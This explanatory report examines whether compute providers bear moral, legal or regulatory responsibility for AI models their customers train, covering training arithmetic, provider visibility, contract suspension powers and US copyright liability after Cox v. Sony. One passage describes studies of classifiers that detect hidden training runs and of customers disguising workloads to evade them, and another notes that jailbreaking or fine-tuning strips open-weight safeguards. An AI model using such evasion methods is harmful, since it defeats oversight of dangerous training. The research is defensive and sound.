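# Responsibility of compute providers for AI models trained by their customers

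## Who supplies computing power for AI training, and what can "responsible" mean?

Compute providers are the companies, universities and public bodies that give others access to the processing power, or "compute", needed to train AI models. Compute comes from specialised chips, many thousands of them in the largest cases, wired together in a data center. Most developers (the parties that decide how a model is trained and train it) do not own enough compute, so they rent it, borrow it or receive it as a grant. Some of them then release a model that infringes copyrights, helps a criminal write malware or does damage that nobody foresaw. Whether the provider should be held responsible for any of this is unsettled. The candidate rules come mostly from law developed for other intermediaries, such as internet hosts, arms brokers and banks.

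### What developers use the compute for

A modern AI model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and the code that runs them. In training, the developer feeds the model examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. The first stage, pre-training, gives the model its general abilities. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In the next stage, fine-tuning, the developer or anyone else who holds the weights continues the training on a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as radiological images, to make the model better at one task or to change how it behaves. Inference is the use of the finished model, as when someone types a question and chips run the weights to produce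 an answer.

Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with fractional parts. The total for a run is a simple product:

total FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

A training run on 2,304 of Nvidia's B200 chips would use about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in ninety days, if each chip can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training and the run achieves 40% of that speed. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) points out that a provider can do this calculation for its own customers because it bills them by the chip-hour.

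Once a model is trained, its developer can keep the weights on servers it controls and sell access to them, which lets it patch the model, ban a user or withdraw the whole service. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". The developer can't reverse an open-weight release, because every copy works without its help, on hardware it doesn't know about, and anyone who holds a copy can pass it on. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight AI, adds that users can get round the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning the model or by jailbreaking it, which means writing prompts that override its limits. A compute provider can stop a training run by cutting off the customer partway through, but cutting the customer off after an open-weight release leaves the model in circulation.

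### From chip to end user

*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer-protection agency, describes the supply chain. It studies Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The chain starts with chip designers such as Nvidia and AMD, which send their designs to manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan. The designers decide what their chips can do and which buyers get them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also design AI chips, but at the time of the study customers could use each company's chips only through that company's own cloud.

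The chips go into data centers, whose operators arrange the land, power, cooling and the fast networks that let thousands of chips work on one problem. The cloud company, often the same firm, sells access. It sets the prices and terms of use, and decides who may open an account and whose order comes first when chips are short. The data-center operator and the cloud company normally leave all decisions about the model to the developer, which chooses the training data, the size of the run, the safeguards and the tests, and decides whether and in what form to release the model.

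A finished model needs a host, which runs it for others and can filter or refuse requests. The host may be the developer or a cloud marketplace such as Amazon's Bedrock, which offers models from several developers. Businesses build applications on hosted models, and the users of those applications decide what to ask. The delivery company DoorDash, for example, accessed the models behind its voice assistant through Bedrock.

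One company can hold several of these positions. Amazon designs chips, runs a cloud and hosts Anthropic's Claude models on its Bedrock service. A complaint about what Claude did for a Bedrock customer would concern Amazon as the host of a live service that it can switch off. It would be harder to hold Amazon responsible for supplying the chips on which Anthropic trained Claude. This report is about responsibility for training, which arguments about "the cloud" often confuse with responsibility for hosting.

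### Four arrangements

Providers supply compute on very different terms, and four arrangements cover most of the ground.

In plain rental, a provider offers standard compute on standard terms to any paying customer. For instance, Google Cloud publicly advertised a discount of around 56% on certain US machines with AI chips for customers who committed to three years, according to FTC staff.

In a bespoke partnership, the provider designs compute for one developer and either invests in that developer or sells its models. In April 2026, Amazon agreed to supply Anthropic with up to 5 gigawatts of capacity on its own Trainium chips, to invest $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion later, and to offer Anthropic's developer platform inside its cloud. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reported that Anthropic promised to spend $100 billion. Anthropic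 describes Amazon's cloud as its "primary training and cloud provider".

Deals of this kind cover much more than hardware. FTC staff found that the three earlier partnerships included, to varying degrees, equity stakes, revenue shares, consultation rights, advance notice of important decisions and plans to design chips together. At least one agreement in effect barred the developer from releasing a new model on its own service before launching it on the partner's cloud. This gave the provider some influence over the model's release, which a company that only rents out chips would not have.

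A compute grant is free or discounted compute for research, often given as cloud credits. The National AI Research Resource, which the US National Science Foundation opened as a pilot in January 2024, gives American researchers access to compute contributed by government agencies and companies. The grantor earns no rent, but unlike a plain rental cloud, it usually reads applications and chooses which projects to support.

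Overseas hosting means renting compute in a data center in one country to a customer based in another. The British cloud company Nscale runs 2,304 B200 chips in Norway under a contract with a Singapore company called Spring. This is the cluster size used in the calculation above. *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026) cites the Financial Times' finding that Spring belongs to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and brought in nearly three quarters of Nscale's 2025 sales. US export rules kept ByteDance from buying such chips for use in China.

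The practice is common enough to have a Chinese name, *waixun neitui*, roughly "train abroad, infer at home". Caijing's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an August 2026 article on the rising risks of using South-East Asian compute, describes it as a compromise that many Chinese AI companies have settled on, with training, which needs more compute, done in foreign data centers and inference done in China. The practice came under pressure in November 2026, when the US government announced a rule to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026) reports that Nscale faces review under new US chip-export rules as it signs further deals with ByteDance, Tencent and others.

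A single contract can fall under two of these arrangements, because the first three are defined by their terms and the fourth by geography. For example, if a start-up in Jakarta rents machines in Virginia at list price, the contract is both plain rental and overseas hosting.

### Three meanings of "responsible"

People who call a compute provider responsible for a customer's model may mean that it deserves blame, that it should pay compensation, or that it should have done certain things beforehand. A provider can easily be responsible in one of these senses without being responsible in the others.

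Moral blame depends on what the provider knew, what it could have done and what it cared about, whether or not it broke the law. For example, a university may deserve criticism for legally lending its computing cluster to a team with a record of releasing models recklessly.

Liability is a legal consequence that follows harm. After someone suffers a loss, a court decides who pays for it or, in criminal cases, whom to punish. An employer can be liable without being to blame, as when it has to pay for an accident that a careless driver caused while working for it.

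The third meaning covers duties a provider may owe before anything has gone wrong, such as checking who a customer is, keeping records, reporting certain customers to a government and refusing others. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) mainly have this meaning in mind when they argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that compute providers should bear "legal obligations and ethical responsibilities". They propose that providers secure their infrastructure, keep records of use, verify what customers are doing and, in some cases, enforce rules by restricting access. They compare providers to airlines, which must verify passengers' identities, keep records and deny boarding in specified cases.

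The airline comparison also shows how limited such a duty is. An airline that checks every passport has met its duty, whatever a passenger does after landing. If it lets a passenger board unchecked, the regulator can fine it even when no harm follows. Advance duties can still affect liability, because a provider's failure to make a required check gives a later plaintiff good evidence of carelessness.

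### What an accuser would have to prove

Legal systems also differ over what state of mind makes someone liable for harm. Suppose a cloud company rents 2,000 chips to a start-up for three months. The start-up publishes an open-weight model, and a criminal uses it to write malware that shuts down a hospital. The hospital sues the cloud company.

Under strict liability, the hospital has to prove its loss, a sufficient causal link, and that the rule covers this kind of activity. It doesn't have to prove that the company was careless, or what the company knew or intended. Courts have long applied strict liability to blasting and keeping wild animals. The argument for it is that whoever profits from a risky business should bear its costs and insure against them. The argument against it is that if a cloud company pays the same whether or not it checks its customers, its main options are to charge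 everyone more or turn away anyone who looks unusual.

To win a negligence claim, the hospital must also show that the company failed to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this test as a formula in a 1947 case about a drifting barge. An omission is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Suppose a background check costs $10,000 and lowers the chance of a $1 billion disaster by one in ten thousand. The check is worth $100,000, so skipping it is careless. If it lowers the chance by only one in a million, it is worth $1,000, and the company can reasonably skip it. The test is hard to apply to compute because nobody has a good estimate of P when the customer signs.

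A rule based on knowledge requires proof that the company was aware of the wrongdoing. Much depends on how specific that awareness must be, because every large cloud provider knows that some of its customers misbehave, but few know when a particular customer is about to. Knowledge rules also reward companies for monitoring less, since knowing less lowers their legal risk. Courts limit this by treating deliberate blindness as knowledge, at least where the company already suspected the truth and took steps to avoid confirming it.

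Intent is the hardest to prove. The hospital would need evidence that the company wanted the harm to happen, for example that it marketed its chips to malware writers. A business that only wants to be paid will almost never have that intent.

Vicarious liability in copyright depends on whether the defendant had the right and ability to stop the infringement and profited directly from it. A defendant can meet both conditions without knowing about the infringement, so vicarious liability does not fit on this scale.

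### Why compute is a hard case

The provider's contribution is plainly large, since today's large models would not exist without someone's chips. One cloud company told the FTC that the quality of AI results is "mostly constrained by the amount of AI training computing resources" available. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, puts Anthropic's compute bill for half a year at $8.9 billion, less than a third of it for serving customers.

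A provider accused of helping a customer can reply that the customer would otherwise have rented elsewhere. This is a fair reply when the machines are standard and capacity is plentiful, but it weakens when capacity is short or the law closes off the alternatives. In November 2026, Chinese AI companies were hurrying to reserve Nvidia capacity abroad for fear of new US restrictions, according to *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a Reuters report in AsiaOne. Later that month, the Beijing developer Moonshot AI dropped a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia after the new US rule, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Moonshot may have found other chips, but customers who queue for capacity or abandon deals of that size do not have many equivalent suppliers.

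Developers also have less need for a big provider after pre-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, and cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 such examples. Someone who adapts an open-weight model for a harmful purpose may need very little compute, in which case the firm that rents it out has contributed little.

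Compute is also general-purpose. The chips that train a model to write malware can train a model of protein structure just as well. This largely holds even in bespoke partnerships. One cloud company in the FTC study reasoned that if its partner ran out of money, it could resell the infrastructure or use it in-house.

The provider also commits its chips before the model exists, when even the developer cannot say what the model will be able to do. New capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, and tests before deployment do not reliably predict behaviour in use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In this respect, a compute provider is more like a power company than an arms dealer, who knows what a rifle does. Few people would hold a power company responsible for what its customers build.

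The electricity comparison, however, overlooks how long training runs last and how closely some providers work with developers. A run takes weeks or months, and the provider supplies computing power throughout. Egan and Heim note that a provider can restrict or shut off cloud access at any moment, whereas exported chips cannot be taken back. A provider that knew nothing when it signed the contract may therefore learn something during the run, while it can still act on it. Some providers can learn a great deal. Partners in the FTC study had access to model specifications and developers' testing methods, and some agreements allowed them to place their own engineers inside the developer's company.

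## What can a provider see of a customer's training run, and what can it stop?

A compute provider can stop a training run far more easily than it can understand one. By default it knows who is paying, which chips they have rented and for how long, and how much power and network traffic the machines use. It normally can't read the training data, the code or the weights, and it learns the customer's purpose only if the customer explains it. Yet its standard contract may let it cut off the customer's access immediately. This difference matters because most legal tests depend on what a provider knew or could control.

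### What a provider sees by default

Heim and colleagues compared the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six commercial ones. The table summarises what they found.

| What the provider may hold | Examples | Does it collect this? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer information | name, billing address, card details, internet address, times of access | Yes | Yes, much of it |
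| Billing records | type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly, if at all |
| Cluster measurements | power draw, network traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Chip measurements | how busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Contents of the work | code, training data, training settings | No | Nothing to disguise |

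Billing records are the most dependable evidence, because a customer can use only the chips that the provider has assigned to it. Evidence of the customer's identity is much less dependable. A provider may learn little even from a true name, as with Spring, the ByteDance company that rents Nscale's chips in Norway. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers investigate who ultimately owns or controls a high-risk customer, as banks sometimes do.

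Universities that lend out machines hold similar records. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) used a large academic AI cluster's routine logs of power use, chip activity, clock speeds, network traffic and the timing of each job.

The contents of a customer's training run stay private largely because providers promise not to look at them. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, promises in its June 2026 customer agreement that it "will not access or use Your Content" except as necessary to run the service or to comply with the law or a binding government order. This promise has a commercial purpose, though a sceptic might also find it legally convenient. Weights and training data are a developer's most valuable secrets, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft all build models of their own. Few developers would put those secrets on a competitor's machines without such a promise.

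Providers that have a custom partnership with a developer may know more, because some agreements give them access to details of the model. A provider that only rents out computing power relies much more on what it can infer from the outside.

### Estimating the size of a run

Suppose a customer rents 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the generation before the B200, for 30 days. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the run achieves 40% of that speed. Thirty days is 2,592,000 seconds, so:

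total FLOP = 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 10²⁵

The provider can estimate the run's total computation from its own bill, which would show 7.2 million chip-hours, and the chips' peak speed, which is in Nvidia's specifications. It has to estimate only the utilisation, the share of peak speed that the run achieves. The total would be about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 30% utilisation and about 1.3 × 10²⁵ at 50%. Even at 100%, which is impossible, it would be 2.6 × 10²⁵, so a poor guess about utilisation still gives roughly the right answer.

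Engineers also use "utilisation" to mean how heavily a chip is loaded, which is different from the utilisation in the formula above. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the power industry's problems with AI, puts utilisation in this sense at close to 80% for chips in training. A chip can be loaded that heavily while spending much of its time moving data, so using 80% in the formula would give twice the true total.

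A provider can use this arithmetic to quickly find the customers who might be training the largest models. An American executive order of October 2023, since rescinded, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. To reach that total in 90 days at 40% utilisation, a developer would need about 32,000 H100s. Each provider has few customers of that size and knows who they are without inspecting anything.

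The bill, though, gives the provider only an upper limit on the size of a training run. The customer in the example could have trained one model with 10²⁵ FLOP, trained ten models with 10²⁴ each, or spent the month on inference without training anything. Network records help a little, because machines can't easily share a training run if they can't communicate with each other.

The total number of operations also doesn't show whether a model is dangerous, since harmless and harmful models can take the same number. Heim and colleagues defend using the total as a first filter, arguing that new capabilities and the risks that come with them are likely to appear first in the models that use the most compute. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, adds that a compute threshold works only as long as models trained below it remain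 harmless. A large total is therefore a reason for a provider to ask its customer about the model.

### Telling training from other work

A provider can look for physical traces that its chips are training a model. Unlike inference, training works backwards at each step to find how each weight contributed to the error, then changes the weights. In a large run, thousands of chips also calculate together and then pause to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls about once a second.

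Data-center operators have their own reason to distinguish training from inference. They can safely connect more servers than their power supply could support at full load, provided the servers rarely peak together. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centers in which inference left about 21% headroom for this practice, while training left only about 3% because its peaks coincide.

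Researchers have used such traces to build automatic classifiers. In 2024, Heim and colleagues cited one that distinguished AI jobs of ten different designs with 95% accuracy, but they doubted it would do as well in a commercial cloud, because the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware. A 5% error rate could also be far too high if every error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

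*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) is the most thorough test of what a cloud provider could detect. Rahman and Tajdari ran 1,404 jobs on nine models of Nvidia chip, covering training, inference, and other work such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Once a second they recorded nine basic readings that the chips already produce, including power, temperature and memory use, none of which exposes the customer's code or data. They then built a classifier from 400 decision trees that each vote on whether a job is training.

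The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It caught 98.9% of training jobs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other jobs. Rahman and Tajdari also tried to disguise training as something else, as a customer might, and repeatedly improved both the disguises and the classifier. Against the hardest disguises, when the classifier had not been trained on that type, accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%.

Even the ordinary error rates would produce many false flags in a busy cloud. If a provider had 1,000 large jobs that were not training and 20 undeclared training runs, a classifier with the study's error rates would flag nearly all 20 runs and about 31 of the other jobs, so about three flags in five would be false. The provider can demand stronger evidence before it raises a flag, but it will then miss more real runs. Heim and colleagues propose that providers ask large customers to declare their workloads,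 compare the declarations with the classifier's results and follow up where the two disagree. That seems a sensible use of a tool this accurate. A rule that treated every flag as proof that the provider knew about a training run would be harder to justify.

Two further studies measured power from outside the chip, mainly for regulators who don't trust the operator's own readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings as the chip ran 17 open-weight language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. Weight updates were especially easy to recognise.

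*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests whether training can be detected from the power use of a whole facility. The method tracks the once-a-second rhythm of a large run as it drifts. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Because it detects only the rhythm, other work with a similar rhythm also sets it off. If the method works in real facilities, even a landlord that supplies only a building and electricity could find out that its tenant was training a model.

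None of these studies tested a classifier on the mix of workloads in a real commercial cloud. Rahman and Tajdari used machines with at most eight chips, Gargiulo and Kulp used one chip, and Kimpson and colleagues had only simulated data. This may not matter much for the very largest runs, because a customer who rents tens of thousands of chips on a fast shared network is probably training a model, and a provider can suspect that without a classifier.

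### Where visibility runs out

Some customers use confidential computing, in which features built into the chip shield code and data from the machine's owner while the work is running. The provider, which otherwise only promises not to look, is then largely unable to. It can still count chip-hours, and the same technology could eventually give it more information. Heim and colleagues describe how customers could prove one fact about a run, such as that they did not use a certain dataset, while keeping everything else secret. In 2024, nobody had yet fully validated these methods in commercial use.

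A developer can also split its work among several providers, each of which sees only its own part. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) concludes that this will be hard to detect unless providers share information. Competing cloud companies have little reason to tell each other about their customers, so sharing would probably require a law or an agreed scheme.

Small fine-tuning runs are the hardest to notice, although one may be all a criminal needs. Any filter based on size is designed to ignore them, and they look much like the everyday work of thousands of other customers.

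### The four roles that Heim and colleagues propose

Heim and colleagues think providers can already do a good deal with what they see. They assign providers four roles, as securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer, and assess how feasible each is.

As a securer, the provider protects the model from theft with guards, firewalls and barriers between customers' work. Heim and colleagues judge the usual precautions good enough against opportunistic thieves if the developer also does its part, but not against state-backed hackers. If thieves took a model's weights because the provider had left a gap in its security, the provider's own failure would have contributed to the harm, whatever the developer intended.

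A provider acting as a record keeper stores information about who used which machines and when. Providers already store most of this for billing. After an incident, investigators could use the records to trace a model to the company that trained it, which would otherwise be difficult if the developer kept poor records or lied. The provider does not have to analyse the records until then.

A provider acting as a verifier takes a more active role by checking what its customers claim. Suppose a developer must report any training run above a certain size and tells its provider that it is training several small models. The provider can compare that claim with the developer's pattern of compute use. Heim and colleagues consider it feasible to measure the compute, and likely feasible to check identities and recognise large-scale training. A provider cannot confirm which data the developer used,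 or whether it ran a particular safety test, without seeing the customer's code or data.

Finally, an enforcer refuses, slows or cuts off a customer's access. This is easy for a whole account but much harder for a single model, because a provider can't block just one model if it can't see which model is running. So if a company trains a reckless model and a medical one on the same account, a suspension may stop both.

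Heim and colleagues acknowledge that reporting duties could intrude on customers' privacy and invite government overreach, and would limit the scheme to the few companies working at the largest scale. They also keep enforcement separate from verification, because a provider may have good reason to act on information it did not gather itself, such as a police tip.

### What the contract lets a provider stop

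Large cloud providers reserve broad powers over their customers. The acceptable-use policies of AWS and Microsoft both prohibit illegal activity and any use "to violate the rights of others". The AWS policy, dated July 2021, has no rule specific to training AI models. Microsoft also bans cryptocurrency mining, although it is legal in many countries. A provider can evidently ban a whole type of computation, so it could ban undeclared large training runs in the same way.

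General wording of this kind is less useful where the law is unsettled. If a developer trains on copyrighted books, its provider can't readily tell whether that would "violate the rights" of the writers, because courts have not agreed on this.

A provider has weaker powers to investigate. AWS "may investigate any suspected violation", and customers agree to cooperate in fixing violations. AWS does not have a full audit right, which would oblige a customer to open its code and training data to an inspector. AWS's promise not to access content also limits what its investigators can examine. A provider could negotiate an audit right with a large customer, or make one a condition of a compute grant, but a developer with other offers might refuse.

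Suspension is the provider's strongest power. Under its customer agreement, AWS may suspend a customer immediately upon notice if it reasonably determines that the customer is in material breach, that the use poses a security risk to anyone, or that it "could subject us, our affiliates, or any third party to liability". The word "could" makes this last condition easy to meet, since AWS need not wait for a court ruling. When Google suspends a project, running workloads shut down and users lose access, according to Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*.

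Termination is slower. AWS may end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice, but the 10,000-chip run in the example above would finish within that time, so stopping it sooner would require grounds specified in the contract. After an ordinary termination, a customer that has paid its bills also gets 30 days to retrieve its content, which would include any partly trained weights. AWS doesn't promise this retrieval period when it terminates for cause, which it can do immediately if the problem can't be fixed.

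A provider can usually intervene using these powers, although whether they amount to the "right and ability" to control infringement is a question of copyright law. But it may not know when to intervene, and it may be reluctant to. Wrongly suspending a large run could set the developer back by weeks and scare off other customers. If the provider has invested billions in the developer, it would also be damaging its own investment.

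The contract also requires AWS customers to cover AWS's losses from third-party claims over their use of the service. A hospital that suffers a malware attack can still sue AWS, because it has not signed that contract, and AWS would recover little from the customer if the customer is an insolvent start-up.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

In 2025, Microsoft cut off a customer over content it had never examined. The dispute concerned stored data and AI services, not a training run, but it shows how a provider can act when its privacy commitments prevent it from examining a customer's content.

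After media reports alleged that the Israeli military was using Microsoft's technology to target civilians in Gaza, the company reviewed documents, interviewed dozens of employees and hired an outside firm to investigate further. In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence of harm to people or of any breach of its terms. It added that it could not see what customers do with its software on their own servers.

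According to Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025), a Reuters report, The Guardian and two partner publications reported in early August on an Israeli military surveillance agency's use of Microsoft's Azure cloud. The Guardian's sources alleged that the military was storing phone calls recorded through mass surveillance of Palestinian civilians, which Microsoft's terms prohibit. On 15 August, Microsoft announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling.

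On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025), the message to employees, stated that Microsoft had not accessed the customer's content at any point. The reviewers had relied on financial statements, internal documents, emails and other business records. These included evidence that the customer used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services, which supported parts of the press reports. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources had "information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

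Neither review examined the customer's content, yet they reached different results. The most likely explanation is that The Guardian had made a precise allegation, which gave the lawyers a particular unit, service and location to look for in the records. A precise allegation would probably help with training runs too. A provider that has billed 7.2 million chip-hours and received no complaint has little to investigate, but it would know where to look if it received a credible report that a named customer was training on stolen data.

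Microsoft may also have had relevant knowledge scattered among its staff. In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft promised stricter checks before it signs national-security contracts and described a new channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. It is also reviewing how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries. An employee with a foreign clearance may learn things that head office does not know, which makes it hard to say what the company knew and when.

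The suspension affected the customer's account more than its data. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes The Guardian's finding that the unit appeared to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, weeks before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to transfer them to AWS. A developer in the middle of a large training run would find it harder to move. It could copy its saved weights to another cloud, but it would need thousands of available chips there to continue the run.

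## When does copyright law make a compute supplier answer for its customer's training?

American copyright law rarely makes a company pay for infringement that a customer commits using its machines. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) made such claims even harder to win by limiting contributory infringement, the usual claim against someone who helps an infringer, to suppliers that encouraged the infringement or sold something with no significant use besides infringement. Authors are now testing the remaining grounds for liability in lawsuits against Microsoft, which built the supercomputers on which OpenAI trained its models, and Nvidia, which gave its customers software for training their own models.

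### Someone must infringe first

Only the owner of a copyright may copy or distribute the work, subject to exceptions such as fair use. Anyone else who does so is a direct infringer, even if they did not know the work was protected. A developer makes many copies before and during training, as it downloads and stores books, cleans the text and splits it into tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model processes.

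Those copies often sit on the provider's disks, but American courts look for the person who caused the copying. In 2008, a federal appeals court ruled on a Cablevision service that let customers record programmes on machines at the cable company's premises. It held that the customer who pressed the button made the copy. Microsoft (2026) relies on this case in its summary-judgment brief in the OpenAI litigation, arguing that it can't be the direct infringer of books that OpenAI downloaded. A provider that only rents out machines can make the same argument about whatever its customers copy onto them.

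A plaintiff who wants money from the provider therefore usually needs secondary liability, which makes one party answer for another's infringement. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) describes its two forms. Contributory liability requires intentionally inducing or encouraging the infringement. Vicarious liability requires control over the infringement and direct profit from it, but not knowledge of it. Both forms require a direct infringer, so the provider is not secondarily liable if the developer acted lawfully.

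Plaintiffs pursue suppliers because few start-ups could pay the possible damages. A court can award between $750 and $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, without proof of financial loss. One dataset in the Nvidia case contains about 196,640 books. If all of them qualified, the minimum award would be about $147 million and the maximum about $29 billion.

### From *Ben-Hur* to file-sharing

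Courts have long hesitated to hold a seller liable for what a buyer does. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, traces the doctrine to a 1911 case about a silent film of the novel *Ben-Hur*. The Kalem Company made the film without permission and sold it to distributors, and theatres infringed the copyright by showing it. The Supreme Court held Kalem liable too, because it had advertised the film for that use. The Court contrasted Kalem with a liquor seller, who does not become an accomplice merely by supposing or knowing that a buyer has unlawful plans.

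Lower courts later went further. In 1971, an appeals court in New York held that anyone who knows of an infringement and "induces, causes or materially contributes" to it can be liable. This was the standard test for half a century, and it would have put compute providers at risk. A company that supplies thousands of chips for a training run plainly contributes to it, so a case against the company would have depended mainly on what it knew.

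In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued Sony because people used its Betamax video recorder to copy television programmes. The Supreme Court borrowed a rule from patent law and held, by five votes to four, that selling a product is not contributory infringement if the product is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". The Betamax met this test because people could use it to record programmes to watch later. Some copyright owners, including the major sports leagues, did not mind this, and the Court held that it was fair use even where the owner objected.

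The test in *Sony* depends on what a product can be used for, even if most people use it to infringe. Sony won although the lower court had found that infringement was the main or most conspicuous use of the Betamax. This is very helpful to sellers of general-purpose chips.

In *Grokster* (2005), the US Supreme Court held that a company that distributes a product intending people to infringe copyright with it can be liable for their infringement, even if the product also has lawful uses. Grokster and a similar company, StreamCast, gave away software for exchanging files directly between computers, and most people used it to exchange copyrighted music and films. The Court found evidence that the companies intended this: they had tried to attract former users of Napster, a file-sharing service that the courts had forced to close, had not tried to filter out infringing files, and earned more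 as people used the software more. The Court added that a failure to prevent infringement would not be enough by itself to make a company liable.

### What *Cox* changed

Cox Communications sells internet access to about 6 million subscribers. Sony Music and other record companies hired MarkMonitor to find people sharing their songs illegally. Over roughly two years, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices identifying the connections those people had used. Cox sent warnings and temporarily suspended some accounts, and a subscriber could lose service permanently after 13 notices. In that period, Cox closed only 32 accounts for infringement, while closing hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. Cox said its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement that MarkMonitor identified.

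A jury found Cox liable for infringing 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion, just under $100,000 a work. The appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia and neighbouring states, threw out the vicarious claim and ordered damages to be reassessed. But it upheld contributory liability, reasoning that it is culpable enough to supply a product to someone you know will use it to infringe copyright.

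On 25 March 2026, the Supreme Court reversed. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of the nine justices, held that a service provider is contributorily liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A plaintiff can prove that intent by showing that the provider induced infringement through specific acts of encouragement, as Grokster did. A plaintiff can also prove it by showing that the provider tailored the service to infringement, meaning that the service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Cox had done neither, and the fact that it knew about the infringement and did too little about it did not establish intent.

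Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had wrongly limited the grounds for holding a supplier liable. In *Grokster*, the Court had expressly preserved other common-law rules of fault, such as aiding and abetting. She gave the example of a customer who tells a shop he needs a new internet connection because another company cut him off for piracy. Under the majority's rule, the shop can sell him one without risking liability. Sotomayor would have allowed courts to infer intent when a supplier is almost certain that a particular person will infringe and helps anyway. She voted for Cox because the notices identified a connection, which a whole household or university might share, and not the person who had infringed.

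Compute providers are in a different position, because each contract is with a particular customer. If a cloud company kept supplying chips for a month after a credible informant told it that a customer was training on pirated books, it would be acting with the kind of specific knowledge that Cox lacked. A court following Sotomayor's approach might well treat that as intent, but under the majority's approach it is still mere knowledge, so the provider is not liable for contributory infringement.

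A plaintiff could argue that the majority's rule is limited to mass-market services. Thomas introduced it by saying that a company is not liable for "merely providing a service to the general public" while knowing that some people will misuse it, and a supercomputer built for a single developer hardly fits that description. However, the test itself has no exception for private deals, and the word "only" leaves little room for a court to add one.

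Lower courts have been slightly more open to liability than the Supreme Court was in *Cox*. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) describes a photographer's case against Twitter, now X, which he says ignored more than 100 notices about his pictures. Six days after the *Cox* decision, a California judge let the claim proceed, noting that Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. This ruling is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's statement that inaction is not enough for liability, and the judge was only deciding whether the case could go ahead. Still, a compute provider would be unwise to ignore specific complaints.

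### The claim over OpenAI's supercomputer

The most important test for compute suppliers is in a Manhattan court, where a dozen lawsuits by authors, newspapers and others were combined before Judge Sidney Stein in April 2025 (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). Microsoft is a defendant in several of them.

Nobody disputes that Microsoft's contribution was large. Microsoft says in its summary-judgment brief that OpenAI had the engineers and could gather the data, but lacked the compute to build increasingly complex models. From 2019, Microsoft supplied the money and the supercomputers, partly to use the resulting technology in its own products.

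The authors allege much the same facts as grounds for liability. According to their complaint, which Microsoft (2026) quotes in a separate motion of 4 September 2026, Microsoft invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and designed, built and maintained a "bespoke supercomputing system" on which OpenAI copied the authors' books. They also allege that Microsoft "knew, or had reason to know" of the infringement, since its engineers' technical work would have revealed that the training data included pirated books. No court has found these allegations true.

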